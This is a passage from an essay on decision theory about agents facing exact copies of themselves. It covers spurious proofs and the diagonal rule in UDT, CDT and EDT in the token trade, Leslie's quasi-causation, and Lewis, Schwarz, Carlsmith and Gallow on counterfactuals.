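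Suppose the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0" has a proof. Then, given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. The first half of the sentence is true because taking the 5 yields $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the 10, and an implication with a false antecedent is always true. So if the sentence has a proof, it is true, and this conditional is provable from the agent's axioms. By Löb's theorem, the sentence does have a proof, so the agent finds it and takes the $5.

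Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid, but its claim about the $10 bill is true only because the agent doesn't take the bill. The same theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate leads this agent to turn down the $10.

The example is a little unfair, since the agent takes the $10 only by default. An agent that tries the shortest proofs first and accepts any pair of payoffs does take the $10, because the honest proof is very short. However, the honest proof gets longer as the world's code gets more complicated, and a spurious one may not. An agent may also rely on someone else to find its proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, constructs an agent that accepts any valid proof and a malicious searcher that gives it a spurious one. Nesov explains in a comment on *A model of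 UDT with a malicious proof searcher* that the searcher only has to ignore the honest proofs. If the searcher found a spurious proof, the agent would act on it and make its conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem this is enough to show that such a proof exists.

So an agent that has proved that its copy's output equals its own can still choose wrongly. The equality implies that the agent gets $200 for giving its token and $100 for keeping it. But if the agent also finds a proof that it will keep the token, it can prove "if I give, I get $0", or the same statement with any other payoff, and keep the token for that reason.

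The same difficulty arises with probabilities. If an agent is certain that it won't give, the conditional probability of any result given that it gives is zero divided by zero, so the formula for EDT is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty would help. An agent might think it would give only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and it should then expect many other things to go wrong too.

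They also consider forcing the agent to try every act at random now and then, so that it learns from experience. This fails for copies. Suppose two copies that normally keep their tokens each give at random one time in a hundred, independently of each other. When one gives, the other nearly always keeps, so giving earns $2 on average and keeping earns $102. The agents learn that keeping is $100 better, as CDT implies. But they have measured the effect of giving alone, and when an exact copy decides to give in the ordinary way, the other copy gives too.

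### The diagonal rule

Nesov proposed a fix, which he summed up as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It is known as the *diagonal rule* or, less formally, "playing chicken with the universe". *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses it in an agent A that reasons in a formal system S, such as PA.

1. If S proves that A will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff such that S proves "if A takes this action, the world returns this payoff".
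3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever stops. The agent can therefore find out whether S proves a statement without limiting the length of the proof.

Suppose this agent plays the token trade against its copy. S proves from the code that the two outputs are equal, and therefore that giving yields $200 and keeping yields $100. If S also proved that giving yields $0, it would have two different payoffs for giving, which would prove that the agent doesn't give. Step 1 would then make the agent give, so S would have proved something false. This can't happen as long as S proves only truths. Each action therefore has just one provable payoff, and the agent gives its token.

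For the same reason, S can't prove what the agent will do. If S proved that the agent gives, it would also prove that the agent doesn't keep, and step 1 would then make the agent keep. S does prove that the copy's output equals the agent's, so it can't prove what the copy will do either. The agent is like AntiBot in this respect, but its designers deliberately kept it from knowing its own action so that it could compare the two actions sensibly. If we assume that S is sound, we can conclude that both copies will give, but S can't prove its own soundness.

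### Can a deliberating person predict their own choice?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about people. In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn argued that a model of decision-making must not contain "any subjective probabilities for acts", explicitly or implicitly. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) applies this principle to games, so players can't begin with probabilities for their own future moves. Isaac Levi summarized a closely related view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

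One argument for this view assumes that the bets you would accept on something show your probability for it. Suppose someone offers you $150 if you give your token. You may well give because of the offer, since keeping would gain you only $100. Accepting it shows what you want, but not how likely you thought you were to give before the offer. Wlodek Rabinowicz took Spohn and Levi to be arguing that probabilities for one's own options are contradictory or incoherent. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi denies that they held this without further assumptions. He says they claimed that such probabilities play no useful role in deliberation.

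James Joyce, Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek all think that a person can deliberate and predict at once. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Hájek replies to the betting argument, among others, and suggests several uses for the probabilities people assign to their own choices. It seems that I can be nearly sure I will order coffee while I am still deciding. Yang Liu and Huw Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that the two sides often just use words differently. If a probability is defined as a disposition to bet, a person can't have probabilities for their own choices while deliberating about them, but one can easily widen the definition to allow this.

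Even if an agent can both predict and decide what it will do, a prediction isn't a decision, because it rests on evidence of what is likely rather than on reasons for acting. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives the example of neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them and predict that you will go, but you haven't decided to.

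A weaker claim is a better match for the diagonal rule. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell considers the idea that one can't always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. The agent with the diagonal rule fits this description from its own point of view. It has its complete source code, and nothing about it is random, but S can't prove what the agent will do.

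The dispute matters more for copies than for most opponents. If you are certain that your copy will match you, your probability that it gives must equal your probability that you give. The *p* in the CDT calculation is therefore in effect a probability for your own act, which Spohn's principle would forbid. In the token trade, a causal decision theorist can do without *p*, because keeping is $100 better for every value of *p*.

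### A plan that undermines itself

Suppose a causal decision theorist has all the knowledge that simulation couldn't provide. She is certain that her copy will do what she does, and she can easily predict her own actions. She considers giving her token.

If she expects to give, she expects the copy to give as well, so *p* is 1. By the CDT formula, giving is then worth $200 and keeping is worth $300, so she has a reason to change her plan. If she expects to keep, keeping is still worth $100 more, so she has no reason to change it.

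The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called an act *ratifiable* if it still looks best once you suppose that you have decided on it. For the causal decision theorist, only keeping is ratifiable against a copy. Against a mirror image, giving is ratifiable, because she knows that if she switched to keeping, the mirror image would switch too and she would get $100.

Critch describes the same situation with two FairBots on separate computers that print their moves at the same time. By the time one prints, the other has already proved that the first will cooperate. On a causal view, the first could print "defect" and collect the larger payoff. Critch calls this reasoning misplaced, because no program can ever get that payoff against FairBot. Soares and Fallenstein make the same objection about copies, and a causal decision theorist can reply in the same way.

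*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes Brian Skyrms's model of this back-and-forth as a process. The agent starts with a probability for each of its acts and treats these probabilities as evidence about the world. It works out which act looks better, shifts some probability toward that act, and repeats with the new probabilities. It stops when one act reaches probability 1 or when neither looks better. In the token trade against a copy, keeping looks $100 better at every stage, so the agent moves toward keeping wherever it starts.

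### High and Low

In the token trade, each player is tempted to take advantage of the other. We can see the effect of causal independence without that temptation in a game where each player picks High or Low and both receive the same payoff.

| | Other player picks High | Other player picks Low |
|---|---|---|
| You pick High | 10 | 0 |
| You pick Low | 0 | 1 |

A causal decision theorist picks High against a mirror image, because High gives you 10 and Low gives you 1. An evidential decision theorist picks High against a copy too.

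Now let a causal decision theorist play against her copy, and let *q* be her probability that it picks Low.

High: 10 × (1 − *q*) + 0 × *q* = 10 − 10*q*

Low: 0 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = *q*

Low is better when *q* is greater than 10 − 10*q*, which means greater than 10/11, or about 91 percent. If she thinks the two moves equally likely, High is worth 5 and Low 0.5, so she picks High. But suppose she has read the records of a hundred earlier games between copies of her, all of which picked Low, and she puts *q* at 0.95. High is then worth 0.5 and Low 0.95. She picks Low, although she knows that her copy will make the same choice and that each would get 10 if both picked High. Her copy also picks Low, and each gets 1.

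Reflecting on her own choice makes the agent's problem worse, because both High and Low are ratifiable against a copy. Once she expects to pick Low, she expects the copy to pick Low, and switching to High alone would earn nothing. In Skyrms's model, an agent that starts with a probability of High above 1/11 moves toward High, and one that starts below 1/11 moves toward Low. At exactly 1/11, both acts are worth 10/11, so the agent moves toward neither.

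This result is odd because an agent who follows a good theory of choice shouldn't need luck to get the 10. A defender of CDT can blame the agent's expectations and say that few agents would begin so sure of Low. That seems right for most agents, but CDT doesn't rule out the expectation, and once the agent has it, the outcome confirms it. Spohn's principle doesn't solve the problem either. Without probabilities for her own acts, an agent who is certain of the match has no value for *q*. She could keep her token without knowing *p*, but which of High and Low is better depends on what the copy does, so CDT would give her no advice.

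### Ignorance or independence?

gRR's CDT agent and the philosophers' causal decision theorist both keep their tokens against a copy, and it is easy to assume that they do so for the same reason. They don't. gRR's agent can't find out that the two outputs are equal, and it would give its token if someone handed it a proof. The philosophers' causal decision theorist has had this information from the start and keeps her token anyway.

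Ignorance can also have this effect on an agent that doesn't care about causation. Suppose an evidential decision theorist is playing against an exact copy but thinks it is a stranger whose move is unrelated to hers. She keeps her token because, given her evidence, keeping it is worth $100 more than giving it. If she learns that the other player is her copy, she gives the token. A better tool for comparing programs would therefore change what she and gRR's agent do, but the causal decision theorist would still keep her token.

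## If you control your reflection, do you control your double?

Leslie used a story about a mirror to argue that certainty of a match should change the causal decision theorist's mind.

You are crossing a plain and come to what looks like a gigantic mirror. You press your hand against it and feel flesh instead of glass. The universe turns out to be symmetric, and you are touching your double, an exact copy of you with left and right reversed. The universe must also be deterministic, or your double could hardly have moved exactly as you did. When you kill a bird with a stone, your double kills one on his side too.

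Until you felt the flesh, you would have said that you controlled the figure in front of you. Leslie himself gives the obvious reason to stop saying so, which is that your double's actions have their own causes. The halves of the universe do interact a little, since you can see your double and bump into him painfully. But if you see a snake creeping up on him, you are frightened because there must be another snake creeping up on you. Each of you runs because of his own fear. In the same way, your double throws the second stone himself.

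So Leslie agrees with the causal decision theorist about what causes what. He denies that nothing else matters to a choice.

### Ensuring without causing

You can't make your double throw a stone, but you can *ensure* that he throws one by throwing one yourself. Leslie calls this *quasi-causation* and insists that it is more than having good evidence of what your double will do. A reliable forecast can make you certain of rain without giving you any way to get rain. In the symmetric universe, you do have a way to get a stone thrown in the other half, because if you were to throw one, your double would too.

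Quasi-causation runs in both directions, so you and your double quasi-cause each other's throws. By contrast, you move your reflection but it never moves you. Suppose a thousand supporters of a party are exactly alike in everything that affects whether they vote. Each of them ensures a thousand votes by voting, and ensures that none of the thousand votes by staying in bed. Their party doesn't get a million votes, because they all ensure the same thousand. Leslie thinks that sharing responsibility in this way doesn't reduce it.

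Quasi-causation can also run backwards in time, since no signal has to pass between the two agents. Leslie imagines that he has faced Newcomb's problem twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could, and that a Professor Laplace has predicted him correctly every time. He supposes that the professor has a computer model of him and his surroundings that runs faster than he does, because he considers backwards causation too strange to be the explanation. By the time he chooses, the model has already taken or left its own model thousand. If he takes the real thousand, he quasi-causes the model to have taken its thousand, which caused the professor to leave the closed box empty. Only the step from the model to the box is causal, and it runs forwards. Leslie concludes that he should leave the thousand alone.

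### CONFESS and DON'T

The next day, the professor sets up a Prisoner's Dilemma. Leslie sits opposite a screen showing a computer replica of him, so accurate that the screen looks like a mirror. He and the replica each have two buttons, marked CONFESS and DON'T. The table gives his winnings in minutes of freedom from prison.

| | Replica pushes DON'T | Replica pushes CONFESS |
|---|---|---|
| He pushes DON'T | 1,000,000 | 0 |
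| He pushes CONFESS | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

He tests the replica before choosing. He bites his tongue and waves his arms anticlockwise, and the replica does the same. He pretends to blow his nose, then darts his hand toward CONFESS, and sees the replica's hand dart forward at the same instant. He concludes that the replica will almost certainly push whatever he pushes, so he pushes DON'T.

Someone might object that the computer could break down at the last moment, and that CONFESS gains you an extra thousand minutes whatever the replica does. Leslie answers with his imperfect actor. The table for playing against the actor is the same, including the extra thousand, so if it were enough to justify CONFESS against the replica, it would also justify CONFESS against the actor. But that would be a mistake, because pushing CONFESS will usually lead the actor to push it too, and you will then spend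 a long time in prison.

Simmons (2015) makes the same point in *Why You Should One-Box in Newcomb's Problem* with a machine that has two buttons. One opens only an opaque box, and pressing it makes the machine put $100 inside just before the box opens. The other opens both that box, which stays empty, and a transparent one containing $10. Nobody would be persuaded to open both by the argument that the opaque box either will or won't contain $100, and that opening both gets you $10 more in either case.

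A causal decision theorist can accept both examples, because her test for dominance already treats the actor and the replica differently. To persuade her, Leslie has to show that the replica's match deserves the same weight as the actor's. He relies mainly on intuition. He presumes that after watching the replica do everything you do for hours, you wouldn't choose CONFESS just because the connection was only quasi-causal.

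The scene is less decisive than it looks, because his tests can't distinguish a replica from live video of himself. Let *c* be your probability that the screen shows a video and the system counts your own button twice. If it does, DON'T earns you 999,000 minutes more than CONFESS. If the replica is real, CONFESS is better by 1,000 according to CDT. CDT therefore recommends DON'T whenever 999,000*c* is greater than 1,000(1 − *c*), that is, when *c* is above one in a thousand. Even a causal decision theorist with a faint suspicion about the screen would push DON'T, so our own readiness to push it may come partly from the same suspicion. The token trade is a better test, since *c* would have to be above one half there.

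Doubts about the causal facts can also raise a problem for CDT. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, note that if declining the thousand *causes* the predictor to have placed the million, CDT agrees with EDT that one should decline it. They argue that causal decision theorists face a dilemma if a person could properly judge that Newcomb's problem involves this unusual kind of causation. Leslie had set that possibility aside and claimed only "quasi-causation".

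### How good a replica do you need?

The professor's computer would be hard to build. Leslie points out that scanning a brain in enough detail would probably destroy it with X-rays, and that in a chaotic system even a spectator's gravitational pull can soon change what happens. So if quasi-causation matters in ordinary life, it has to work with poor replicas.

Lewis had a generous idea of what could serve as one. His examples include a working model 1/148 the size of the original, beads on an abacus and marks on paper, but he thought the most readily available replica was another person in the same predicament. His threshold for a replica's reliability comes from averaging two probabilities. Let *A* be your probability that the replica matches you if you take the smaller prize, and *B* your probability that it matches you if you decline. Let *m* be the smaller prize and *M* the larger. By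 the EDT formula:

Declining: *B* × *M*

Taking: *m* + (1 − *A*) × *M*

Declining is better when *B* × *M* is greater than *m* + (1 − *A*) × *M*. Dividing by *M* and writing *r* for *m*/*M* gives *A* + *B* > 1 + *r*, so the average of *A* and *B* must be above (1 + *r*)/2.

The measure has to be the average of how often your partner matches you when you give and how often they match you when you keep, because matching you in only one case is not enough. A partner who always gives will match you whenever you give and never when you keep, so the average is only 0.5. You should then keep your token, since your partner would have given theirs anyway.

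For the token trade, the threshold is again 0.75. Leslie applies the formula to a much smaller temptation, in which confessing adds just one minute to the million. Then *r* is 0.000001 and the threshold is 0.5000005, the figure he gives. He also expresses this threshold as a correlation, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and gets 0.000001, which is *r* again. In general, the correlation has to be greater than the smaller prize divided by the larger. For the token trade, that means greater than one half. In the version written as code, the copy's probability of giving also had to be higher by more than one half when the agent gave.

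Leslie says he could still have strong reasons to push DON'T if the computer went wrong 8 percent of the time. For the actor, he considers error rates of 35 percent and even 49 percent. The next table works out these cases for his game and for the token trade. The figures are what CDT gives if the partner is the actor and what EDT gives if it is a replica.

| Partner's error rate | DON'T (minutes) | CONFESS (minutes) | Give token | Keep token |
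|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 920,000 | 81,000 | $184 | $116 |
| 35% | 650,000 | 351,000 | $130 | $170 |
| 49% | 510,000 | 491,000 | $102 | $198 |

His higher figures are correct for his game, but only because the prizes are so unequal, as he says. In the token trade, you should keep your token against an actor who fails 35 percent of the time, even though you do influence the actor.

Leslie sees no relevant difference between a computer that errs 8 percent of the time because of an irregular power supply and one that errs just as often because its model of you is crude. He also rejects the common idea that declining the thousand makes sense only if the predictor is almost certain to be right. Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers, presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. Leslie answers that he would take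 only the closed box, which by the EDT formula has an expected value of $600,000, compared with $401,000 for both boxes.

Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor is infallible, and attributes the thought to a well-documented cognitive illusion. The formulas support his argument. If your partner in the token trade fails to match you with probability *e*, EDT favors giving over keeping by 100 − 400*e* dollars. This rises steadily to $100 as *e* falls to zero, with no jump at the end. CDT favors keeping by $100 regardless of the replica's accuracy. So someone who would defect against a copy that is 99 percent reliable needs some further reason to cooperate with a perfect one.

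### Lewis's answer

Lewis didn't think an agent should follow the threshold he had worked out. Below it, the two views of rationality agree that everyone should defect. A case falls below the threshold if your partner is too unlike you, if both of you tend to choose at random, or if the smaller prize is too large a fraction of the larger. Above it, he grants that people who decline the thousand are justified in believing they will probably get the million. He still defects, because he thinks his choice has no effect on whether he gets the million.

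For Lewis, the predictive process can go on before, during or after your choice, as long as you can't affect it. So he would treat the professor's fast computer and the double on the plain alike. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas consist of two Newcomb problems side by side, and only some Newcomb problems are Prisoner's Dilemmas. But Leslie accepts the comparison, and his disagreement with Lewis is about what to do.

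Leslie finds Lewis's conclusion "deplorable", given how often real people wonder whether to trust someone much like themselves, but this doesn't show that the conclusion is false. The two men could agree on every probability and still disagree about the word "regardless". Lewis takes it to mean that the replica's choice stays the same when we suppose that the agent chooses differently, while Leslie thinks the replica would have chosen differently too. Which of them is right depends on what we should hold fixed when we suppose that someone acts otherwise.

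### The limit at genes

Leslie doesn't think you control everything that correlates with your actions. If one person swallows twenty aspirins hoping for a cure and another swallows twenty hoping to die, neither quasi-causes the other to take them, because their actions don't reflect any basic similarity between them.

He uses identical twins to show a more interesting limit. Suppose, as in the tobacco companies' story, that one gene causes both smoking and a serious disease. If you smoke, you may quasi-cause your twin to smoke, because similar genes influence both of you. But you don't quasi-cause your twin to have the gene or develop the disease. On his account, we can quasi-cause behavior that arises from similar causal factors, but never the factors themselves. This lets him cooperate with his double without having to give up smoking for fear that it would show he has the gene.

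The combination is attractive, but the limit is hard to maintain for exact copies. Suppose the template for two players in the token trade was either a program that gives or one that keeps. In one version of the game, you get $200 if your copy gives. In another, there is no copy in the other room, and the organizer inspects the template and pays you $200 if it was the giving program. In both, you may keep your own $100 token. If you give, your copy is certain to give in the first version, and the template is certain to have been the giving program in the second. You therefore get $200 for giving and $100 for keeping in either version. Yet Leslie's limit seems to imply that you should give in the first and keep in the second, because in the second the money depends on a factor behind your behavior.

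Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty. Professor Laplace predicts by running a replica, but he could be just as accurate by reading a gene that determines who takes the thousand. The limit would then imply that you should take the thousand, although people who do so would still find the closed box empty. So Leslie's advice would have to depend on how the professor makes his predictions, even if his record were the same.

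Determinism makes the limit even harder to defend. Suppose you threw the stone. If you hadn't, either the factors behind both throws would have been different, or they would have been the same but failed to make you throw. In the first case, you have as much power to ensure those factors as to ensure your double's throw. In the second, it isn't obvious why they should also have failed to make your double throw. Leslie needs both throws to change while their shared basis stays the same. Functional decision theory uses this kind of supposition when it treats the output of a decision function as changing everywhere the function runs, but Leslie gives no rule for making such a change.

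### Is ensuring more than correlation?

By the end of his paper, Leslie makes quasi-causation sound much less remarkable than it did on the plain. He is willing to say that one marble's bounce quasi-causes another's, though he finds this of little interest. He counts a man and a frog as replicas of each other to the extent that both pull back a limb when a pin pricks it. Quasi-causal correlations, he writes, are "simply non-magical behavioural similarities under another name", and psychologists already study them.

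His discussion of voting shows how much this weakens the idea of ensuring. He suggests that by bothering to vote he may quasi-cause ten, a hundred or a thousand others to vote, yet he may not ensure that any particular one of them does. He admits that some will be Republicans who resemble him mainly in liking to stay in bed. The argument then depends on how much more likely various people are to vote given that he votes, and conditional probabilities can express this without the idea of ensuring. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies similar reasoning to civilizations elsewhere in the universe. It starts from what Douglas Hofstadter calls *superrationality*, the idea that cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent makes the opponent's cooperation more likely.

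When the match is perfect, "ensuring" adds to correlation the claim that the double *would* have acted differently if you had. But Lewis denies this claim, so the word can't be used to refute him. Leslie seems to see this. He doubts that having the term earlier would have settled the matter, and thinks we need vivid stories about idealized cases to get our intuitions working properly.

Few philosophers have taken up the argument in print. PhilArchive lists only five works that cite Leslie's article. In one of them, a manuscript, Simmons mentions quasi-causing in a footnote as a way to decline the thousand without claiming to cause a past prediction. He would rather accept backwards causation than take both boxes if there were no such way.

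*Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (Hill 2022) gives the most direct reply. Modal realism is Lewis's view that every possible world is real and causally isolated from the others. Critics object that if you save a drowning child, a counterpart of yours in another world lets one drown, and if you don't, the counterpart saves one. Either way, one child lives and one dies, so you seem to have no reason to help. One critic, Mark Heller, says the inevitability of the other outcome matters, whatever makes it inevitable. Hill compares this with Leslie's claim that ensuring is as good as causing, and answers that someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should reject both claims. On that view, only causal inevitability counts, and you can add one more saved life whether or not your counterpart saves a child.

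Hill is undecided about Newcomb's problem, so he claims only that a follower of Lewis should say this. It shows that the causal view is consistent, but gives Leslie no new reason to adopt it. Leslie also doesn't have to accept that saving one child ensures the death of another. His view applies only when two agents act alike because of similarities in their natures, and the counterpart here does the opposite of what you do.

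## If you had chosen otherwise, would your copy have chosen otherwise too?

Many versions of CDT value an act by what would happen if the agent did it. Claims about what would happen if something were different are called *counterfactuals*. To evaluate one, we change some facts and keep others fixed, and whether your copy would also have chosen otherwise depends on which facts we keep fixed.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, uses a borrowed example to show that we don't always hold the same facts fixed when we consider what would have happened. Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. The second argument is called *backtracking* because it reasons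 from a different present to a different past. Lewis thinks that either answer can be right in a suitable conversation, but that we normally keep the past as it was.

We can reason about a copy in the same two ways. Suppose you and your copy both kept your tokens. On the first way of reasoning, if you had given yours, the copy would still have kept its own, because nothing you did could affect it. On the second, your program would have had to be different for you to give your token, and since the copy runs the same program, it would have given too.

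Backtracking counterfactuals can be a dangerous guide to action. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, imagines you on top of a tall building with no safety net below. Since you don't want to die, you can truly say that if you were to jump, there would be a net, but that gives you no reason to jump. A causal decision theorist wants a non-backtracking counterfactual, which holds fixed that there is no net and changes only what the jump would affect.

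### Small miracles

Lewis explains counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. "If A were true, C would be true" holds if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. Whether a counterfactual holds therefore depends on what makes worlds similar.

The philosopher Kit Fine objected that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world where he presses it and the signal happens to fail is far more like ours than a world in ruins is.

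In reply, Lewis compares several worlds where Nixon presses the button. He assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic, so two worlds that obey them are exactly alike either at all times or at none. A world where Nixon presses the button without any breach of our laws must therefore differ from ours throughout its history. Another world matches ours until just before he acts, when a few extra neurons fire in his brain, contrary to our laws, and he presses the button. Lewis calls this breach a "tiny miracle". A second tiny miracle could stop the signal, but Nixon's fingerprints would still be on the button and the click would still be on a tape. Removing every trace would take an enormous miracle in many places at once.

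The world with one tiny miracle is the one that gives the expected answer, so Lewis ranks the kinds of similarity to make it the closest:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

Suppose you stand before an ordinary mirror and press "keep". In the closest world where you press "give", a miracle makes a few of your neurons fire differently, and your hand moves to the other button. Light from your hand reaches the glass, and your reflection presses "give" too. Holding the reflection's hand on "keep" would take a second miracle to interfere with the light. Your own hand would still have moved, so that world would match the actual one only approximately, as it would if Nixon's signal failed.

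With the copy, the same neurons fire in your brain, but no light or signal carries the change into the other room, so the copy still follows the laws of nature and presses "keep". Making it press "give" would take a second miracle, in the copy's brain, and would also spoil the perfect match in that room. So if you had given your token, you would have been $100 worse off, as in the earlier CDT calculation. The miracle plays the same role as cutting the arrows into your act in the causal graph. In Leslie's symmetric universe, it would break the symmetry.

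Lewis designed his ranking to explain why the past doesn't depend on the present, but it also covers a copy that moves at the same moment as you, because it counts matching regions of space as well as of time. Still, the ranking can't prove Leslie wrong about his double. Lewis says we must use the counterfactuals we already accept to find the right standard of similarity, not the reverse, and he fitted his ranking to cases like Nixon's. Someone who thinks copies are a special case can ask for a different standard there, but must then say what it is and why it doesn't also imply that there would have been a net below the building.

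### Schwarz's duplicates

In the 2008 blog post *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, Schwarz applies small miracles to a game between two perfect duplicates in a deterministic universe. Each player picks option 1 or option 2. If both pick option 1, each gets 0; if both pick option 2, each gets 1; and if they pick differently, each gets 2. The duplicates know that they will pick the same option, so option 2 seems better.

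Schwarz writes, "I would like to reach this conclusion even with causal decision theory", but doesn't see how. Suppose both players pick option 2. In the closest world where one of them picks option 1 instead, a miracle happens in that player's brain, and there is no reason to expect one in the other's. The players would then have picked differently and received 2 each. But if a player actually picks option 1, no miracle occurs, and the duplicate picks option 1 too.

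Tossing a coin doesn't help the duplicates, because their coins must land the same way, so they would get either 0 or 1. Two strangers who each tossed a fair coin would average 1.25.

Schwarz wonders whether we should consider only the closest worlds that the agent thinks might be actual. In the token trade, an agent who is certain of the match would then compare $200 for giving with $100 for keeping, and would give. But this result depends on her certainty. If she thought there was one chance in a million that the copy would malfunction, the worlds she thinks might be actual would again include some where the two moves differ. The closest of them might well be a world where only her own move changes, in which case she would keep the token after all.

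A month later, in *Ah, sh, push it!*, Schwarz discusses a similar game that Reed Richter published in the 1980s. You and a duplicate each have a button. If you both push, you each get €10. If neither pushes, you each lose €1,000. If only one of you pushes, you each get €100. Schwarz thinks it would be "crazy not to push".

Let *p* be your probability that the duplicate pushes. By the CDT formula:

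Pushing: 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 90*p*

Not pushing: 100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,100*p* − 1,000

Not pushing is better when *p* is above about 92 percent. A causal decision theorist who becomes confident that she will push, and therefore that her duplicate will, has a reason not to push. If she then decides not to push, she expects the duplicate not to push either, which gives her a strong reason to push. So neither act is ratifiable here, whereas both were ratifiable against a copy in High and Low.

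Richter replied in the comments that a pair might have played this game a thousand times and pushed every time. If you know that you will push, and think that you should, you have given up simple CDT. Schwarz agrees that CDT doesn't let an agent be both confident and reflective here. The only stable probability of pushing is about 92 percent, where CDT rates the two acts as equally good. Schwarz finds something wrong with this rating, since one of the acts is certain to lose the agent €1,000.

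### Whiteboards light-years apart

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the point with a software example, in which you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, puts it far away, and gives you both exactly the same inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and markers. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000.

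If you want certain words to appear on your copy's whiteboard, you only have to write them on yours. This works even if the whiteboards are light-years apart and no signal could arrive in time. If someone offered you $10 million to make the two boards different, you would fail whatever you tried. Like Leslie, Carlsmith thinks this control without causation is a reason to cooperate, so you should send the million.

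He also objects to the numbers CDT uses. Suppose you are 99 percent confident that your copy will take the $1,000. CDT then values sending the million at $10,000 (a 1 percent chance of receiving $1,000,000) and taking the $1,000 at $11,000. But if you send the million, your copy does too, so you should expect to receive $1,000,000, not $10,000.

Soares made a similar complaint about the $0 and $300 payoffs in the token trade. The twins' choices match in every possible world with the same past and the same laws of nature.

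A causal decision theorist can answer that counterfactuals are meant to cover impossible cases like this. If determinism is true and Nixon didn't press the button, then the past and the laws of nature ruled out his pressing it, but we can still say what would have happened if he had. The same objection also applies to the outcomes Carlsmith prefers. If the twins' code in fact makes them keep their tokens, then both giving is just as impossible as only one giving. Anyone who compares the acts of a deterministic agent has to consider at least one impossible outcome.

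Carlsmith can point out that before deciding, the agent can't rule out that both give or that both keep, but it can already rule out a mismatch. The causalist may reply that we often care about outcomes we have ruled out. A woman on a roof is certain that she won't jump and die, but death is still her reason for not jumping. However, she has ruled out death only because she has ruled out jumping, and she still thinks that jumping would kill her. The agent in the token trade has ruled out a mismatch whichever act it chooses. This is a better objection to CDT than simply saying that a mismatch is impossible, though Lewis would say that it again treats the copy's choice as if it depended on the agent's.

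Suppose someone copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your code on Monday, together with Friday's inputs, already settled the result. Carlsmith accepts a surprising consequence of his view, that by choosing on Friday you in a sense decide what Monday's code was always going to do. He thinks this is hardly stranger than deciding the future in a deterministic world, where the future was already settled too.

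### Giving up the laws, the past, or neither

Gallow describes the underlying difficulty as a conflict between four attractive claims about a deterministic world. If you had chosen differently:

1. there would have been no miracle;
2. the universe would have begun in the same way;
3. something would have been different.

The fourth claim is a rule for combining counterfactuals. If Q and R would both have been true, then whatever follows from them together would also have been true. The laws and the beginning of the universe together determine everything that happens. The first two claims and the rule therefore imply that nothing would have been different, which contradicts the third claim.

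Lewis gives up the first claim. Cian Dorr and others give up the second, and say that the universe would have begun slightly differently and obeyed the same laws. A change before the copying could lead both players to give, but it need not. A tiny early difference might lead to a particle that strikes only your computer and turns its "keep" into "give". If we also require the changed history to contain two exact copies that work properly, then both give, but a different past alone doesn't guarantee this.

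Each way out also causes problems for CDT with bets that Gallow adapts from Arif Ahmed. In this case, you are certain there are no miracles, and you must take one of these bets.

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take *a* and collect $10. But suppose Lewis is right about counterfactuals. If you take *a*, then had you taken *b*, a miracle would have occurred and you would have won $11. If you take *b*, then had you taken *a*, a miracle would have occurred and you would have won nothing instead of $1. CDT therefore recommends *b* on the basis of payoffs you are certain you won't receive. A similar bet on how the universe began raises the same problem for Dorr's view.

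Gallow keeps the first three claims and drops the rule for combining them. On this account, we evaluate a counterfactual by intervening on the agent's choice in a causal model. Your choice doesn't influence whether there are miracles, so there would have been none if you had chosen otherwise, and *a* is the better bet. Your choice doesn't influence how the universe began either, so that would also have been the same. But we can't put both facts in one model with your choice, because the variables in a correct model must be able to take every combination of values, and deterministic laws and a given beginning together allow only one choice.

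Gallow's method protects CDT from the bets without making it cooperate with a copy. Your choice doesn't influence the copy's, so if you had given your token, the copy would still have kept its own. In a separate model, we can also say that if you had given your token, you would both still have been properly working copies. We can't combine these two statements, because properly working copies never choose differently.

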